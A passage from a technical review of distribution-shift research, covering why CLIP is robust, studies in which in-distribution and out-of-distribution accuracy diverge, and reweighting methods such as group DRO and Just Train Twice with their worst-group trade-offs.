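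CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes of its robustness separately. To test the effect of language, they found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images and this text, as in CLIP, and another set on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, far below CLIP. Starting training from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

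Fang and colleagues then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs that did produce robust models. They took a network pretrained on the images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness. CLIP's training loss didn't explain its advantage either, nor did different wordings of the class descriptions.

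Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution, and that captions help mainly because they make it easy to collect varied images. The comparison between models trained on the same images is strong evidence that language is not the direct cause. The evidence against dataset size as the cause is weaker, since it relies on experiments with subsets of ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. "The training distribution" is also a very broad explanation. It could mean that a network learns more general features from varied photographs, or that CLIP's training data already included many sketches.

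### Generalising, or having seen more

Sketches are out of distribution for a network trained only on ImageNet photographs, but they may not be for CLIP. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for the test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images used to train open versions of CLIP. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in the training data and 35% of those without a similar image there.

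That comparison doesn't prove that seeing similar images causes higher accuracy, since common objects drawn in a common style may be easier to recognize. The researchers therefore removed similar images from the training data and retrained CLIP. They started with a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they deleted every training image more similar to it than the closest ImageNet photograph was. They did the same for other test sets.

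| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without 8.3 million images similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Without 5.7 million images similar to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Without 12.4 million images similar to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Deleting the training images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on it by only about five points, and the model was still 30 points above the line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that very similar training images are one factor but not the main one. They also pointed out that CLIP could still have learned what sketches look like from the images that remained. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, they deleted similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals and objects.

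A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (drawings, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures) or ambiguous cases, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They found that the 2023 dataset still contained at least 11 million renditions after the deletions. Their new dataset, LAION-Natural, contains 57 million images that a classifier identified as natural. They trained CLIP on it, and on mixtures of the same size in which renditions replaced some of the natural images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

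| 57 million training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions was less than half as high, while accuracy on natural images did not fall. The proportions were similar for training sets from 4 to 57 million images, so it is less likely that size alone would solve the problem. Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe CLIP's apparent generalisation to renditions as largely an illusion, which is fair as a description of the benchmark scores. But some of what CLIP learned from photographs did carry over, since models that had seen more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. The 17.8%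 may also be slightly too high, because the sorting was about 98% precise on validation images and LAION-Natural could still contain around a million images of other kinds.

In the same experiment, replacing 13 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by 0.7 points and raised it on renditions by 23 points. Adding renditions without removing any natural images slightly improved accuracy on natural images too. The small loss therefore came from keeping the training set the same size, and a developer who can add more data can avoid it. But once renditions are in the training data they are no longer unfamiliar, so adding them avoids the shift more than it teaches the model to generalise across it.

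On shifts other than renditions, such as ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the models trained only on natural images were as far above the line as those trained on ordinary LAION data. Their robustness to new viewpoints and backgrounds therefore didn't depend on drawings or paintings. It could still depend on photographs with similar viewpoints and backgrounds, which nobody removed from the training data. According to the 2023 study, such photographs are hard to filter out because test sets such as ImageNet-A don't have a clear style that a classifier could recognise.

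Newer work tries to separate CLIP's ability to generalize from its exposure to similar data in training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of styles. More varied styles helped substantially with an unseen one, but models that had seen similar examples still did better. Clipart and paintings helped with sketches, while infographics and quick doodles did little or slightly lowered accuracy. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on real images combining concepts that never occurred together in the pretraining data, and found that success even on these depends on how often the individual concepts appeared there. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues for harder tests of such models, to approximate data they have not seen before.

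## Re-analyses that find the opposite pattern

OOD accuracy can rise with ID accuracy across many models but fall as ID accuracy rises within smaller groups of them. The more accurate models can also do worse on some groups of test images. In a large 2022 survey, Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and reported no trade-off in any of them. Teney and colleagues write that this didn't match their own experience.

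### Tissue slides, one network at a time

Teney and colleagues ran their main experiment on Camelyon17, the tissue slides on which Miller and colleagues had found no clear line. They took ten copies of DenseNet-121, a standard image network, which the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds. They froze every layer except the last, reset that layer to random weights, and trained it by ERM for one to ten passes through the data (epochs). They used ten seeds for each combination of network and number of epochs, which gave 1,000 models. Models built on the same network share its features and differ only in how the last layer weighs them.

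These models had very similar ID accuracies, so the researchers also trained last layers in groups of 24 with an extra term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

$h$ is the set of features that the frozen network computes from image $x$, and $g_i(h)$ is last layer $i$'s highest class score. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i$ shows which features affect that score most. The product is large when two layers depend on the same features, so the extra term encourages them to use different ones.

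For nearly every network, the ERM models trained for different numbers of epochs formed a line along which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, although their ID accuracies differed very little. The diversified models extended this line, and for some networks they also showed OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy to a peak before declining. Choosing the training time therefore involves a trade-off in the second sense, because the number of epochs that gives the highest OOD accuracy gives slightly less than the highest ID accuracy. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Miller and colleagues had found that changing the number of epochs moved both accuracies in the same direction.

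Plotting several networks together can hide a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy within each one. Suppose three networks start at 95.0% ID and 72% OOD accuracy, 95.6% and 80%, and 96.2% and 88%. Longer training then raises each network's ID accuracy by 0.4 points and lowers its OOD accuracy by 3 points. Across all six models, counting each network before and after the longer training, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is still +0.82.

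Teney and colleagues give several reasons why earlier studies could miss the pattern. Much of it appears only across different training times, and networks that differ in overall performance are hard to compare. Teney's team plotted all ten networks together, using only models trained for ten epochs, and got the vertical band that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Because this test both pooled the networks and fixed the training time, it shows that a survey designed this way can't detect the pattern, but not how much of the problem comes from pooling. The falling lines came from differences in training time, so they would have disappeared at a fixed ten epochs even if each network had kept its own plot.

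### Five more datasets

The same researchers then trained models on five other datasets, which they picked without knowing what pattern to expect. This time they used only common methods, such as ERM and class balancing, without a diversity term. They ran each method with ten seeds and recorded both accuracies after every epoch. Three of the datasets come from WildTime, a collection in which the test data are more recent than the training data.

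| Dataset | Task | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime preprints | Sort scientific abstracts into 172 categories | Clear trade-off, both between epochs and between methods |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds, scored on the worst group | Falling, with full fine-tuning and with linear probing |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments, scored on the worst group | Pronounced trade-off with full fine-tuning, minimal with linear probing |
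| WildTime yearbook | Tell male from female portraits | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| WildTime hospital records | Predict whether a patient will soon be readmitted | Mostly rising |

Teney and colleagues count inverse patterns in four of the five datasets, but some are much stronger evidence than others. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset built around a misleading background. The preprints are better evidence because only the date changed. The trade-off in the yearbook data is small, although it may matter to a developer choosing among the best models.

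Their plots highlight two epochs from every training run, the one with the highest ID accuracy and the one with the highest OOD accuracy. The second can't have lower OOD accuracy or higher ID accuracy than the first, so the pair would suggest a trade-off even if both accuracies only fluctuated at random. The overall pattern of points and the clear differences between methods are more convincing evidence of a trade-off than the highlighted pairs.

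Their review of earlier work found further cases, including three benchmarks for natural language inference. Kaplun and colleagues had also found a subset of CIFAR images on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, so the choice of images can matter as much as the choice of models.

### Searching for images that reverse the line

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a general search for such subsets, called OODSelect. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the familiar data and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ is right on example $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the search selects example $j$. For a subset of size $S$, the search looks for

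$$\min_{s}\ \mathrm{corr}\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{D}),\ \Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{S}\textstyle\sum_j Z_{ij}s_j\Big)\right) \quad \text{subject to } \textstyle\sum_j s_j = S$$

where the correlation runs over the models. Nobody could try every subset, so the researchers let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, added a penalty for missing the target size, and used gradient descent. They chose the examples with 60% of the models, tuned the search with another 20%, and measured the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

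The chest X-ray models had to detect whether an image showed any abnormality. They were trained on four image collections, and the shifted images came from a hospital in Boston. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 across all 71,433 shifted images, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 (77%). The detailed results instead give −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.83 for 50,000 images (70%), so the reversal is clearer in the smaller subset.

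The next table uses the detailed results and the largest subset that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count as reversed. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusually bad models can't dominate it.

| Shifted data | Correlation, all examples | Share selected | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
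| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS, everyday objects from another photo collection | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches after training on other styles | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that rank correlation leaves their conclusions unchanged. That is true of the X-rays and the online comments, but not of PACS or hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the selected images is positive.

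### Does the search guarantee its own result?

Selecting images to reverse a correlation will naturally reverse it for the models used in the selection, so the harder test is whether the reversal holds for other models. Recht and colleagues proposed a skill-and-difficulty model in which a more skilled classifier has a better chance of classifying any image correctly. If that model were right, a search could find only accidental reversals, which would disappear with new models. On the X-rays, the reversal weakened but persisted when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families of architectures.

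Other ways of picking images didn't produce as strong a reversal. The correlation was 0.84 in random samples of 10,000 X-rays, −0.37 on the 10,000 that models most often misclassified, and −0.99 on the 10,000 that OODSelect chose. Difficulty therefore explains some of the reversal in this dataset, but not most of it.

However, the researchers used separate models for selection and testing but the same X-rays for both, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could recognise a similar group among new patients. The selected X-rays were also similar to the rest in the available records. For example, 68% had a finding in the category "Pleural Other", against 61% of all the images. AI models gave inconsistent descriptions of what the selected photographs in other datasets had in common.

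If the trend reverses on three quarters of the images, it must rise very steeply on the remaining quarter. Suppose the best models are 10 points more accurate than the worst across all the X-rays, but 3 points less accurate on the selected 77%. They must then be about 54 points more accurate on the other 23%. The rising line still correctly describes accuracy averaged over all patients.

The selected images need not involve a spurious feature either. In a task with two classes, a model that predicts the true class more often will score worse on any subset where more than half of the labels are wrong. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues treat label errors as one kind of general difficulty, and their control with the most misclassified images doesn't fully rule this out. But wrong labels alone could reverse the correlation on 70% of the X-rays only if more than 35% of all the labels were wrong,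 which seems too many. Class imbalance alone is also an unlikely explanation, because 39% of the selected X-rays were labelled as normal, compared with 38% of the full set.

On the image subsets, the accuracy of zero-shot vision-language models rose with their accuracy on the familiar data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If wrong labels were the main cause of the reversal, the better zero-shot models should have scored worse too, provided they were good enough at these tasks for their ranking to be meaningful. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what the other models learned from the training data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn that this does not prove vision-language models are robust, since these models were never trained specifically on the familiar data, or may have seen both datasets.

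The search thus finds real groups of images on which better models do worse, at least in the larger datasets. The proposed explanation is less certain. In the NeurIPS abstract, the researchers claim only that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of mixing different kinds of examples, and their evidence supports that.

### Can a benchmark with a rising line test for spurious features?

On many popular benchmarks, ordinary ERM gives the highest OOD accuracy, and better ID accuracy comes with better OOD accuracy, even though spurious features should hurt models after a shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concludes that most of these benchmarks don't change the spurious features in a way that harms the models, so they can't test whether a method stops models from relying on those features.

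They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance, and report that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. In the two-feature example, the model that ignores the unstable feature does worse on both datasets after the mild shift than one that relies on it fully. Ignoring the feature helps only when the shift is larger.

*Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a set of images with planted correlations between animals and backgrounds, made an earlier version of this criticism. It notes that in the satellite data from WILDS, the mix of labels differs between Africa and other regions, but the test images are just several years newer and don't reverse the relation between region and label. Waterbirds does contain a misleading background, but its test images show no new type of environment.

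An audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line. They list the few datasets that meet their conditions and recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a spurious relation without an experimenter. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says researchers tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use, but that he sees critical situations where such training isn't enough.

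The argument is convincing about how to compare methods for avoiding spurious features. If the background stays informative in the test data, a method can't score better by ignoring it. But the argument doesn't show that these benchmarks misrepresent the shifts people meet. New cameras, later years and different hospitals are real changes, and if accuracy on shifted data still rises with accuracy on familiar data for most of them, that helps show how often spurious features cause a trade-off. Selecting only datasets where this correlation disappears would make the problem look more common than it is.

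Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar reply to their work, that a correlation isn't spurious if it still helps on average after the shift. They answer that some harmful associations, such as those between occupations and gender, are so widespread that they appear in both the training and the test data. A model can score well on average by using these associations and still be wrong about people who don't fit them. This is a good reason to report results for each group separately, but it doesn't make the average wrong.

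### Memorised label errors

The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can also break down when a network memorises wrong training labels. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, study data with a few signal features, which determine the true label, and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to it. A model can't fit wrong labels using the signal features, so to fit every training example it has to give the nuisance features some weight. On familiar data, many small weights may do little harm because their effects largely cancel. If a shift moves many nuisance features in an unfavourable direction, the effects add up.

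Their theorem covers a linear classifier that uses $k$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The shift leaves the signal alone and moves the nuisance features against the classifier by an average of $\gamma$, weighted by the size of their weights, with random variation of size $\sigma$. If no positive example has a score above $c$, and $c$ is at most $k\tau\gamma$, the shift turns such an example's answer negative with a probability of at least

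$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma - c/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right)$$

For an invented case with $\tau = M = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.25$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, this minimum is 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

In simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. A larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier used more nuisance features. With clean labels, larger training sets raised both accuracies.

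The weakness of this result is that it depends on the direction of the shift. In the simulations, Sanyal and colleagues designed the shift to hurt a particular trained classifier by moving each nuisance feature against the weight the classifier had given it. When they turned the shift towards a right angle to the weights, the rising line gradually returned. Miller and colleagues' theorem explains why this matters, since a random direction in many dimensions is almost at a right angle to any fixed classifier. Sanyal and colleagues argue that an exact right angle is unlikely and that a slight misalignment is enough, but in their simulations the clear reversal appeared at angles below 45 degrees.

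Sanyal and colleagues trained about 400 networks on real satellite images, using training sets in which 90% of the examples followed a fixed pairing of region and label. They then tested the networks on images taken later.

| Training labels | Do the networks fit every training label? | ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Rise together |
| Noise added with a probability of 0.5 | Yes | One falls as the other rises |
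| Noise added with a probability of 0.5 | No, because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller networks | Rise together, but less closely |

Removing the pairing of region and label but keeping the noise brought the correlation between accuracy on familiar and shifted data close to zero. The reversal therefore needed wrong labels, a spurious feature and complete memorisation. On Colored MNIST, the two accuracies also rose together with little label noise and moved in opposite directions with more. Noise at a probability of 0.5 is extreme, so these experiments provide little evidence about datasets with only a few wrong labels.

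The resulting trade-off is avoidable. In the theory, the signal features are enough for perfect classification and don't change under the shift, so a classifier that used only those features would be perfect on both distributions. The obvious remedies to try are cleaning the labels or stopping training before the network memorises them, although Sanyal and colleagues leave a proper comparison to later work.

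### Choosing a model and predicting its accuracy

Developers usually choose models, and decide when to stop training, by accuracy on held-out familiar data. Miller and colleagues saw the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data as a reason to keep doing so, since a single score would be enough. This remains sensible for shifts like the one to ImageNet-V2, but on the WildTime preprints and Waterbirds it led to models with lower OOD accuracy than others from the same training runs.

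Choosing models by ID accuracy can also bias research. Angarano and colleagues found that modern architectures improved OOD accuracy more than special training methods did. Teney and colleagues criticise this comparison because it kept only the version of each model with the best ID accuracy, so it could not have detected a method that gives up some ID accuracy for a larger OOD gain. *Spawrious* has the same weakness. It reports no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but it tuned its models for ID accuracy and got 98% to 99% from every method, a range so narrow that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

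Labels from the new source are often expensive, so researchers have tried to predict OOD accuracy without them. Two models agree on an image if they give the same answer, so counting agreements requires no labels. According to Sanyal and colleagues, Baek and colleagues found in 2022 that pairs of neural networks that agree more often on familiar data also agree more often on shifted data, a pattern they called agreement on the line. A developer who uses agreement to predict accuracy has to assume that both follow the same line. For example, if pairs that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 77% of shifted ones, the developer would predict 77% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy.

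This assumption can fail badly when models share a spurious feature. Two networks that both classify by colour in Colored MNIST would agree on every training and test image, even though their accuracy would drop from 85% in training to 10% on the test set. No method that uses only unlabelled images can rule out this kind of error, because the same images and predictions are compatible with different correct labels.

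Testing on a small labelled sample from the new source avoids the assumption. By Hoeffding's inequality, with about 600 independent examples, the chance of overstating one model's OOD accuracy by 5 points or more is at most 5%. A developer using the sample to choose among 100 models needs about 1,500 examples to keep the chance of overstating any of their accuracies by that much to 5%. Tissue slides would require more examples, since many images from one slide are nearly alike.

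## Trials of reweighting: gains for the worst group and their cost on average

A network that has seen very few waterbirds on land often misclassifies them, and the simplest remedy is to give those examples more weight in training. This reweighting suits subpopulation shift, in which only the groups' shares of the data change. Trials with and without weights show how much accuracy on familiar data the network loses for each gain on the rare group.

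### Importance weighting

Let $p(x,y)$ be the distribution of the training data and $q(x,y)$ that of the later data. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by $q/p$. On average over the training distribution, the weighted loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y)=\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

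because $p$ cancels. The weighted average over the training examples therefore estimates the average loss on the later data. Developers can also leave the loss alone and sample the examples in proportion to their weights, as Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

Suppose 950 of 1,000 training examples belong to a common group and 50 to a rare one, but the two groups will be equally frequent in the data the model later sees. The weights are $0.5/0.95 \approx 0.53$ and $0.5/0.05 = 10$, so each rare example counts 19 times as much as a common one. The objective changes from $0.95\,L_{\text{common}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{rare}}$ to $0.5\,L_{\text{common}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rare}}$, where $L$ is a group's average loss. This can change which model has the lower average error. A model with error rates of 2% on the common group and 40% on the rare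 one has an ordinary average error of 3.9% and a weighted average of 21%. A second model, with error rates of 6% and 10%, has a higher ordinary average (6.2%) but a lower weighted one (8%).

The weighted estimate is noisier, because half of it now rests on 50 examples. If losses have the same variance $\sigma^2$ within each group, the variance of the estimate is

$$\left(\frac{0.5^2}{950}+\frac{0.5^2}{50}\right)\sigma^2 \approx 0.0053\,\sigma^2$$

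compared with $0.001\,\sigma^2$ for the ordinary average. That is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 190 examples.

Importance weighting fails when the later data contain something the training data lack. If no training photograph shows a cow on sand, $p$ is zero for such pictures and there is nothing to weight. The developer also has to know $q$, or at least each group's share of the later data, and often doesn't.

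### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test, doesn't need the later shares. It looks for the model

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\,\max_{k}\,\hat L_k(f)$$

where $\hat L_k$ is the average training loss on group $k$. The average loss on any mixture of the groups can't exceed the loss on the worst one, so a low maximum protects against every possible mixture. It doesn't protect against groups that are missing from the training data.

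The algorithm gives each group a weight $g_k$ and repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the current loss of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\nu \hat L_k)$, where $\nu$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network by gradient descent on the weighted loss.

With two groups at weights of 0.5 each, losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and $\nu = 0.1$, one round moves the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. Ten rounds at the same losses would move them to 0.27 and 0.73. The weight keeps shifting towards a group as long as its loss is the highest, so a group with many wrong labels, whose loss stays high whatever the network does, can end up with most of the weight.

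The algorithm works with small batches of examples, and Sagawa and colleagues found that it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They also proved that for convex problems, where any local minimum of the loss is also a global one, training with some fixed set of group weights would give the same model. For deep networks there may be no such weights. On MNLI, they grouped sentence pairs by label and by whether the second sentence contained a negation. Sampling all the groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, lower than the 66.4% from ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

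### Why the weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, that share no longer had any clear relation to the weights. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same answer, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. (Each of the differently weighted models was a majority vote of nine networks, which makes its answers steadier, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

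The effect can take a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the models with the most extreme weights needed more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually stop after three or four.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the loss of effect with a linear regression that has more parameters than training examples. The parameters are the numbers the model learns, as distinct from the weights on the examples. Each step of gradient descent adds multiples of the $n$ training inputs to the parameters, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus some combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all $n$ examples. Example weights change the steps training takes, but any training that brings the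 error to zero ends at this solution.

The proof allows the weights to change during training, so it covers group DRO as well as fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues extended it to very wide neural networks. As the width grows, the predictions of a network trained for a long time with reweighting approach those of one trained with ERM.

In classification, the parameters never converge, because raising the score for the correct class always lowers the loss slightly. For linear models, their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier. Giving an example a whole-number weight has the same effect as duplicating it, which doesn't change that classifier. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed the theory behind Byrd and Lipton's result along these lines in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

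These proofs apply to linear or extremely wide models at the end of very long training. They do not rule out that reweighting helps a network whose training stops earlier.

### Strong regularisation

If a network fits every training example, its training loss is close to zero on every group, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit by stopping training after a few epochs (one, for the image networks) or by increasing the penalty on large parameters. On Waterbirds, they made the penalty 10,000 times stronger than usual.

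| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual penalty | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| ERM, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and adjustment for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

Under the strong penalty, the network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets right. ERM reached only 35.7% accuracy on the rare group's training examples, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

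Accuracy fell from that 97.5% to 84.6% on new images, because 56 training pictures are too few to learn from reliably. The adjustment in the last row adds $C/\sqrt{n_k}$ to each group's loss, where $n_k$ is the number of examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and only 0.03 for landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight.

Each further gain in worst-group accuracy down the table comes with a larger drop in average accuracy. Group DRO with the usual penalty gained 17 points on the worst group without lowering average accuracy. (On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, it gained nothing without stronger regularisation.) The strong penalty added 7.7 points on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points. The adjustment added another 5.9 points and lowered the average by 2.9.

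Other kinds of regularisation don't necessarily help. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of importance weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Zhai and colleagues prove for wide networks that the result stays close to ERM unless the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. The effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which is awkward for a developer who calculated the weights from known group shares.

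### A different loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the usual loss function. Let $m$ be an example's margin, meaning how far its score lies on the correct side. For large margins, the usual loss is close to $e^{-m}$. A weight of 19 turns it into

$$19\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-2.94)}$$

which has the same effect as lowering the margin by about 3. This matters when margins are around 5, but hardly at all once training has pushed them to 1,000. Wang and colleagues use a loss that declines as $1/m^{\alpha}$ instead. With $\alpha = 1$, the weighted loss is $19/m$, the loss of an example with a margin 19 times smaller, and this remains true however large the margins become.

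For a linear model with two clusters of data, the new loss provably works well with weights close to the cube of the imbalance. If one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class should get a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

They then trained networks past the point of a perfect fit on images of cats and dogs, with ten cats to every dog, and on a small part of CelebA. Networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 points more accurate than those trained with the weighted version of the usual loss. Stopping training early improved accuracy with both losses, and they report a statistically significant advantage for the new loss only on the cats and dogs. The experiments show that the weights can work in a network that fits all its training data. Because both test sets were balanced, the experiments don't show how much the weights lower accuracy on familiar data.

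### Methods that need fewer group labels

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, such as the background of each photograph. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first network's mistakes instead. They train it by ERM for a limited time and list the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second network on data in which each listed example appears many times.

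On Waterbirds, the list contained 87.5% of the training pictures of waterbirds on land. These pictures made up 19.1% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The choice of pictures within each group mattered little, since replacing each one with a random picture from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%. The first network's training time mattered more, and the method worked well at 40 to 60 epochs but worse outside that range. A network that fitted every training example would leave the list empty.

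An even simpler method is to balance the data, either by sampling classes or groups equally or by discarding examples until the classes or groups are equal in size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared balancing with more elaborate methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Balancing matched the best of them, trained faster and added no settings to tune. Even balancing classes, which requires only the ordinary labels, can improve accuracy on the worst group, according to *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022).

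Unlike weighting, discarding examples changes which points the boundary has to separate. In Nagarajan and colleagues' theory, shrinking the majority reduces the geometric skew that leads a classifier to use the background. Byrd and Lipton also found that discarding examples of one class clearly changed a network's answers, and that weighting the loss did not undo the change. But discarding leaves less data to train on. Cutting Waterbirds to four equal groups of 56 would leave 224 of its 4,795 training images.

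Another method keeps the features learned in ordinary training and fits only a new last layer on data with balanced groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that this is enough to stop a network relying on spurious features. If so, an ordinary network has already learned to recognise the bird and only gives the background too much weight. Teney and colleagues' tissue-slide experiments also suggest this, since different last layers on the same frozen network differed widely in OOD accuracy. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trains the features on one part of the data and the last layer on another. He reports consistently good results compared with group DRO and Just Train Twice.

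### What the gains cost

The table compares methods on Waterbirds and on recognising blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are the rare group. Each pair of figures gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. The cost is the points of average accuracy lost for each point gained on the worst group, relative to ERM in the same study. Sampling groups equally is one form of the balancing that Idrissi and colleagues recommend.

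| Method | Study | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | Cost | CelebA | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Sagawa and colleagues | No | 97.0%, 63.7% | – | 94.9%, 47.8% | – |
| Equal sampling of groups | Sagawa and colleagues | Yes | 95.1%, 88.0% | 0.08 | 92.9%, 83.3% | 0.06 |
| Group DRO | Sagawa and colleagues | Yes | 93.5%, 91.4% | 0.13 | 92.9%, 88.9% | 0.05 |
| ERM | Liu and colleagues | No | 97.3%, 72.6% | – | 95.6%, 47.2% | – |
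| Just Train Twice | Liu and colleagues | No | 93.3%, 86.7% | 0.28 | 88.0%, 81.1% | 0.22 |
| Learning from Failure | Liu and colleagues | No | 91.2%, 78.0% | 1.13 | 85.1%, 77.2% | 0.35 |
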